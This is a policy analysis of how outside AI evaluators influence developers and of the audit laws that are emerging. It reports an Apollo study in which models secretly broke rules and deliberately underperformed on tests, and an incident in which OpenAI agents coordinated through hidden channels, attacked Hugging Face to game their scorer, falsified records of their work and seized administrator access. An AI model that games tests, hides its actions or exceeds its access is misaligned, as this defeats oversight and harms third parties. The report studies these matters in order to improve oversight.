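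Evidence of cause and effect is unusually good here because OpenAI listed the changes it made in response and METR checked them against the published research. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the research. METR had used that comparison to discuss OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria.

### Apollo's study of training against scheming

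Apollo has worked more closely with OpenAI, as a research partner. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to train scheming out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained the models with deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The rules in this study forbade covert actions.

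The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, spanning more than 180 settings, that were very unlike the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. In another version of o3, which the researchers had given a hidden goal before the training, the training only partly reduced covert actions, and further probing still revealed misbehaviour.

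The main caveat is that the models often recognised in their written reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made the models behave better, so they could not rule out that it explained some of the improvement.

A large fall in covert behaviour during tests may mean a much smaller fall in real use, because training may have made the model better at recognising tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it believes are real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 8.2%. If training raises that share to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, even though the model behaves no better in real use.

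The study is good evidence that a developer adopted an evaluator's tests for its own research. OpenAI had already invented the training method, and Apollo contributed demanding tests of whether it worked. But the study covered only experimental versions of the models, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI changed the ones it sells.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, less than a year after the study, OpenAI's agents cheated and hid their actions on a much larger scale. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face through its own security alerts and disclosed its responsibility on 21 July. Eight days later, it agreed to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate.

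METR had published a list of questions for such investigations the day before. Six of the seven questions OpenAI agreed to closely resembled ones on METR's list, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. METR and OpenAI had probably been discussing the terms already, so the list may have been part of the negotiation. Either way, OpenAI accepted much of METR's method. It left out questions about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

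*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what the agents had done. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible because of design mistakes. It had meant the agents to work separately, but they found they could leave each other messages in a service for installing software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack.

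The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also read the records of their work and reject any code obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also learned to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, all of it small in scale.

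The investigators analysed this material with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of whose agents had taken part in the incident. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of the model. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

METR's investigation focused almost entirely on the week from 7 to 13 July. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This was outside the investigation's scope, so METR could not say whether the agents had used that access to start a rogue deployment.

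### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's response disrupted its work much more than anything it did after the gpt-oss review. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' chain of thought whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

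These changes are not good evidence of METR's influence. OpenAI attributed them to the attack and to the abilities of its next model, Astra. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident. In its technical report, OpenAI said only that the outside assessment had "informed its own analysis". METR probably helped OpenAI understand what had happened, but the attack alone was reason enough for every change.

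METR's effect on public knowledge is much clearer. Platformer had told its readers that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, and corrected this after reading METR's report. OpenAI also reported the same day that most of the agents already had the correct answers, so METR does not deserve all the credit. But METR explained the motive in more detail, and readers could compare the two accounts.

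Politicians used the report too. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited METR's findings and asked why OpenAI had limited the investigation. The next day, Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating the breach. At a hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September, METR's president told senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what researchers had actually observed (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Altman declined to appear, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The attack was already public, so the Senate might well have acted without METR, but senators would have known less about what happened.

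Outsiders also made an important discovery without OpenAI's permission. According to Blumenthal's letter, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. METR, by contrast, relied mainly on a message board inside OpenAI and the records of agents that had used it. Donors therefore can't assume that the evaluators with the best access will find everything.

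### Warnings that did not change enough

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had described this kind of behaviour two months before the attack. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. In July OpenAI tested its agents with reduced safeguards, and some of the tasks were impossible. It did not monitor the agents' chain of thought in these tests, though it already did so in much of its training. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

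This is the clearest case of an evaluator's warning failing to prevent what it warned about. But METR had described a general tendency and had not publicly told OpenAI to monitor this particular test. OpenAI's own staff had also noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand its significance, and an outsider's warning could get lost in the same way.

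The release of GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI launched it on 3 September, eight days after METR's report, and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal. Safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation, warned that technical changes in Astra could make future investigations harder. METR had argued since March 2025 that developers should keep AI reasoning readable, and its investigators relied heavily on the agents' reasoning to explain the attack. OpenAI released the model anyway, though it had probably settled the design long before the investigation. It promised to monitor Astra-class models whenever they used tools, but that monitoring will be less useful if the reasoning is harder to read.

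Private advice may have worked better than public warnings in some cases. METR tested internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI and told both companies about specific weaknesses to fix.

### No documented delay or cancellation

There is no documented case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an outside evaluation. In 2025 OpenAI promised to explain how outside assessments had "shaped deployment decisions", but its examples were changes to its tests and evidence it had considered before a release. None involved postponing a release. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack did cause delays, but an accident prompted the pause, not an outside evaluation.

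Apollo's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4 comes closest to showing that outside evaluation changes what developers do. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. It released a later version in May 2025, saying that its own tests had found similar problems and that it had largely fixed them. Apollo's advice may have made Anthropic take the problems more seriously, but Anthropic already had its own reasons to fix them.

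Donors can't point to a release that their money is known to have delayed or stopped. This would count more heavily against evaluators if they had often asked for a delay. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in all five of its reviews, so those reviews gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw a model. A developer could also postpone a release because of an evaluation but give a commercial reason, and an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could not correct it.

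Lawsuits may have changed some products more than outside evaluation has. Transluce simulated 690,853 conversations between chatbots and users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of the relevant conversations, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6% and a competitor's model, Grok 4.5, in 36%. In Platformer's view, deaths linked to chatbots and the lawsuits that followed had pushed companies to improve. If so, Transluce measured a change that others had caused. Such tests are still useful because without them the public would have only the companies' word that their chatbots had become safer.

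### How methods reach developers

Outside evaluation has the best record of influencing developers when evaluators and developers work together. Anthropic consulted ARC Evals before it wrote its policy, METR exchanged detailed questions and answers with OpenAI about gpt-oss, and Apollo designed experiments with OpenAI's staff. Developers also run evaluators' tests themselves. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used virology questions that SecureBio had written and kept private, because models could learn the answers if they were public, which would make the test less useful.

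Companies that would never invite an outside evaluator in can still use what evaluators publish. METR's *Published company policies* collects the safety policies of many developers, along with two example policies, and offers help to companies writing their own. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, which at least one government unit uses. The effect of publication is hard to measure because a company can copy a public method without telling anyone.

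Hiring could also spread methods, but there is little evidence that it has. Holden Karnofsky helped METR word its 2023 proposal, but Anthropic had adopted its policy before he joined the company. Christiano, who contributed much of the thinking behind the proposal, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation only recently. A former evaluator working at a developer might greatly improve its tests without anyone outside knowing. Developers could easily state in their system cards which tests came from outside and who brought them in.

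## Whether law can replace developers' permission

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can ignore them or decline to invite the evaluator back. A law could remove the second option. By December 2026 Illinois had passed a law that will require yearly outside audits, and the European Union had given its own officials the power to evaluate models. Six companies had promised the White House to bring in outside auditors, but nobody can penalise them if they don't.

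### What the laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by stating that none did. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. Neither law requires an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

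In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires each large developer to retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year from 2028. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed a California bill with a similar audit requirement, which that state's governor vetoed.

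The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it lets developers do the testing themselves. Article 92 also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model through its AI Office or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model for this purpose. It can use this power when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it has complied, or to investigate a serious risk. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

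Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its code of practice, which has stricter requirements than the Act itself. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to another already known to be safe enough or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception may apply often while evaluators are so short of staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

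| Rule | Outside evaluation | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure only | Developer, if it wants one | No rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure only | Developer, if it wants one | No rule |
| Illinois's Act | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer | Developer |
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission decides on one | Commission | Commission |
| EU code of practice | Expected of signatories, with exceptions | Developer | No rule |

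Only the EU's power lets someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. An evaluator such as METR could examine an unwilling company only under this power, and only if the Commission appointed it.

### What an Illinois auditor could see and report

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that the Senate sent to the House, says the developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything the law makes the developer publish. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises, and may restrict their notes and hold them to confidentiality rules.

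Evaluators now have to negotiate for such access, so this would be a real gain. But the bill gives auditors no explicit right to run their own tests on a model or to interview staff. It protects employees who tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a danger, but not those who tell the outside auditor. An engineer who knew of a problem might therefore hesitate to tell the auditor.

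The audit is also much narrower than an evaluation of a model. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote a framework, followed it and published the required documents, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. It could also drop a commitment, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

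The audit also covers the bill's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This part of the audit could matter more, because an auditor would have to compare what a company tells the public with what it writes privately. METR did this with Anthropic's "factor of 2", but only because Anthropic let it read the private version.

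The developer redacts the auditor's report and publishes it within 30 days. It may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. This is a narrower right than Anthropic has over METR's reports, from which it can redact anything non-public. However, the state also receives a redacted copy, so no official routinely reads the whole report.

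The weakest part of the law is that each developer picks and pays its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, and can pick a more lenient one the next year. The bill does forbid payment that depends on the results. It also forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while the two invest together in products for clients.

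Illinois could fix this with few changes to its bill, which already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering the law. The state could collect auditors' fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

The penalties are small too. Only the attorney general can sue a developer that skips its audit, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. At the top of METR's advertised pay range, employing six researchers for four months would cost about $1 million (6 × $503,000 ÷ 3). The first fine could therefore be cheaper than a thorough audit, though skipping the audit would be embarrassing.

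All of this is at least a year away and may never happen. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers, and Congress could override the Illinois law before the first audit. The engrossed bill also lets a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if that law or document requires outside audits at least equivalent to the state's. That condition is sensible because it stops a federal promise of self-regulation from replacing the state's audit requirement.

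### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far chosen a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls that each company promised to set up:

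- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

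This is a reasonable design. The direct line from auditor to board is like the one Transluce negotiated at OpenAI, and the Accord would extend it to six companies. The signatories say the controls should give the public confidence, but the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish what the auditor finds.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated its mission as accomplished.

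The administration has applied some pressure since then. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and agreed the first deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to hold a board review by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

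The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, before anyone has examined anything. Still, because the deadline for hiring auditors is public, a company that has hired nobody by January will have to explain why.

The wording has also changed. In September the companies promised to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, and in December to "hire" an auditor. If the administration means "hire" literally, the new wording favours firms that charge fees over METR, which takes no payment from developers. The Accord leaves the choice of evaluator open. Desai complains that it does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments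 of very different quality. For example, one might hire a firm that helped to design the controls under review.

Several kinds of organisation would like to evaluate AI models. Curi described a race to become the trusted evaluators, with businesses such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already testing AI systems for clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models, which some people thought unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. Each developer would also have a motive to fail the other's models. Donors have spent years building teams that could do this work well, but under the Accord a developer is free to choose a less demanding evaluator.

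### Government evaluators

Governments could do the testing themselves, but they may still need developers' permission. The strongest example of a government tester is the UK's AI Security Institute. It began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, and by 2025 it had about £66 million a year, far more than most nonprofits in the field. It employs its own researchers and can work with classified information, for instance about weapons. But it isn't a regulator and, like METR, it tests unreleased models only because developers agree to it.

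The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had much less money. Congress allowed its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in 2024, about a seventh of what donors committed to METR over six months in 2026. The centre cannot compel developers to hand over models either.

*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House and four developers reviewed a voluntary framework under which companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Evaluators have often had less than a month, but this window still leaves out most of the period in which a developer uses a model internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal use.

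Both institutes depend on whoever is in power. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. That June his administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and directed it towards national security. The British government had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February, and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. These changes left much of the technical work in place, but they show how quickly a minister or president can narrow the questions an official evaluator asks.

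Political donations are another problem. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord for the company, and that he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This is not evidence that anyone has softened a government test. But a government may have reasons to be lenient with a developer even if the developer pays the government's evaluators nothing, and most governments also want their own country's AI companies to succeed.

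Government and donor-funded evaluators can fail for different reasons, so having both is worthwhile even where their work overlaps. A change of government could close an official institute without affecting METR, and a fall in AI companies' share prices could hurt some of the donors behind METR and Apollo without affecting a public budget.

### Whether the science is ready for certificates

A legal duty to audit depends on auditors knowing what to check. Malackowski and Malackowski write that Illinois's law "describes a profession that does not exist". The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but nobody has settled what those are for frontier AI.

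In September 2026, Cotra made the most careful argument for waiting. She thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. But people can't yet usefully discuss those standards, because they don't agree on how large the risk is now, what each company does about it, or how well those efforts work. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. No company's public safety claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor who verified every claim could still miss the main danger.

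Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. This would expose evaluators that are too friendly and help developers learn from each other. Developers find out about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. More detailed reports would let one company try another's methods on its own systems.

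Publication would also bring in scientists outside the industry, who now know too little to contribute much to standards. A catastrophe would harm them like everyone else, but they would gain less than developers' employees from moving fast, so they would probably balance speed and safety differently.

People who share Cotra's view of the science worry about certificates because nobody currently knows what share of dangerous models an audit would catch. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and an audit wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. If the audit catches 60% of the dangerous models, 40 dangerous and 810 safe ones pass, so a certified model has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the audit. If it catches only 20%, 80 dangerous models pass and the chance is 9%, so the certificate is almost no evidence of safety.

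The case for acting now is that many useful checks don't depend on this science. An auditor can check whether a company switched its monitors on, whether staff answered serious alerts within the promised 30 minutes, and whether a public report left out an important sentence from the private one. Even without a theory of misalignment, an auditor could have noticed that OpenAI did not monitor its agents' reasoning in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

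Desai argues that other professions have solved much of the question of who may audit. Financial and cybersecurity assessors have rules on competence, conflicts of interest and quality review, which AI could borrow now. She points to a recent joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This is useful for a business choosing an AI product, but it isn't designed to reveal whether a frontier model is scheming.

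Standards may also improve faster if people have to use them. The first Illinois audits will probably be poor, but they will show which claims auditors could check and which rules were too vague. Meanwhile, models keep improving, so a standard that takes five years to develop may arrive after the danger it was meant to prevent. However, companies tend to do only what a standard requires, and a bad standard can be hard to remove once it is law.

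Cotra and Desai disagree less than they seem to, because Cotra's doubts are mainly about judging models and Desai's proposals are mainly about judging auditors. A legislature could require auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest without deciding how to measure scheming. It could also give evaluators the right to see evidence and publish it, with narrow redactions, before anyone can certify that a model is safe. Such a law would produce the evidence Cotra wants, including from companies that would never volunteer it. It would be much riskier for a legislature to start by setting up safety certificates.

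### What donors would still need to fund

If a law like Illinois's survives, donors should stop paying for the audits it requires. The developer would have to pay for them anyway, so a grant would mostly save a very rich company money. The law would also make other work more valuable.

Audit methods are the first priority for funding. An audit firm has little reason to give competitors a test it paid to develop, whereas a nonprofit or university can publish one for every auditor and government to use. The Illinois law refers to best practices but doesn't set them out, and if independent researchers don't propose any, developers and the firms they pay probably will. Donors could pay researchers to try out proposed checks during real audits in 2027, before the first compulsory audits begin.

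Staff would be scarcer than money. If each of the Accord's six signatories took in a team of six all year, as Anthropic has done with METR, the work would need 36 people, about as many as METR employs. Firms paid by developers could outbid nonprofits for the same researchers, which would strengthen the case for paying to train new ones.

Many questions would also fall outside any legal audit. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm in Transluce's study of chatbots that encourage delusions would probably not qualify, because it reaches people one at a time. And because each developer hires an auditor only for itself, an auditor would have no reason to run METR's trial with programmers or to compare monitoring across companies.

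Somebody must also check the auditors and the official evaluators. The engrossed Illinois bill gives a second team no right to see what the first one saw, and it exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes from the state's freedom of information law. Donors could still pay people to read every published report, compare the redactions and the reasons given for them, and point out where two auditors judged similar facts differently. They could also pay another team to repeat government institutes' tests on models after release. This work is cheap compared with an embedded team, and official evaluators will probably be more careful if they expect it.

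Most countries have no such law. The Illinois requirements apply to companies that do business in the state, and the EU requirements apply to models on the EU market, so a developer that stays out of both places can avoid them. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, and donors can fund more tests like METR's of DeepSeek and Alibaba models without waiting for legislation. Such tests may be the only outside evidence about models whose developers don't invite evaluators and aren't legally required to use them.
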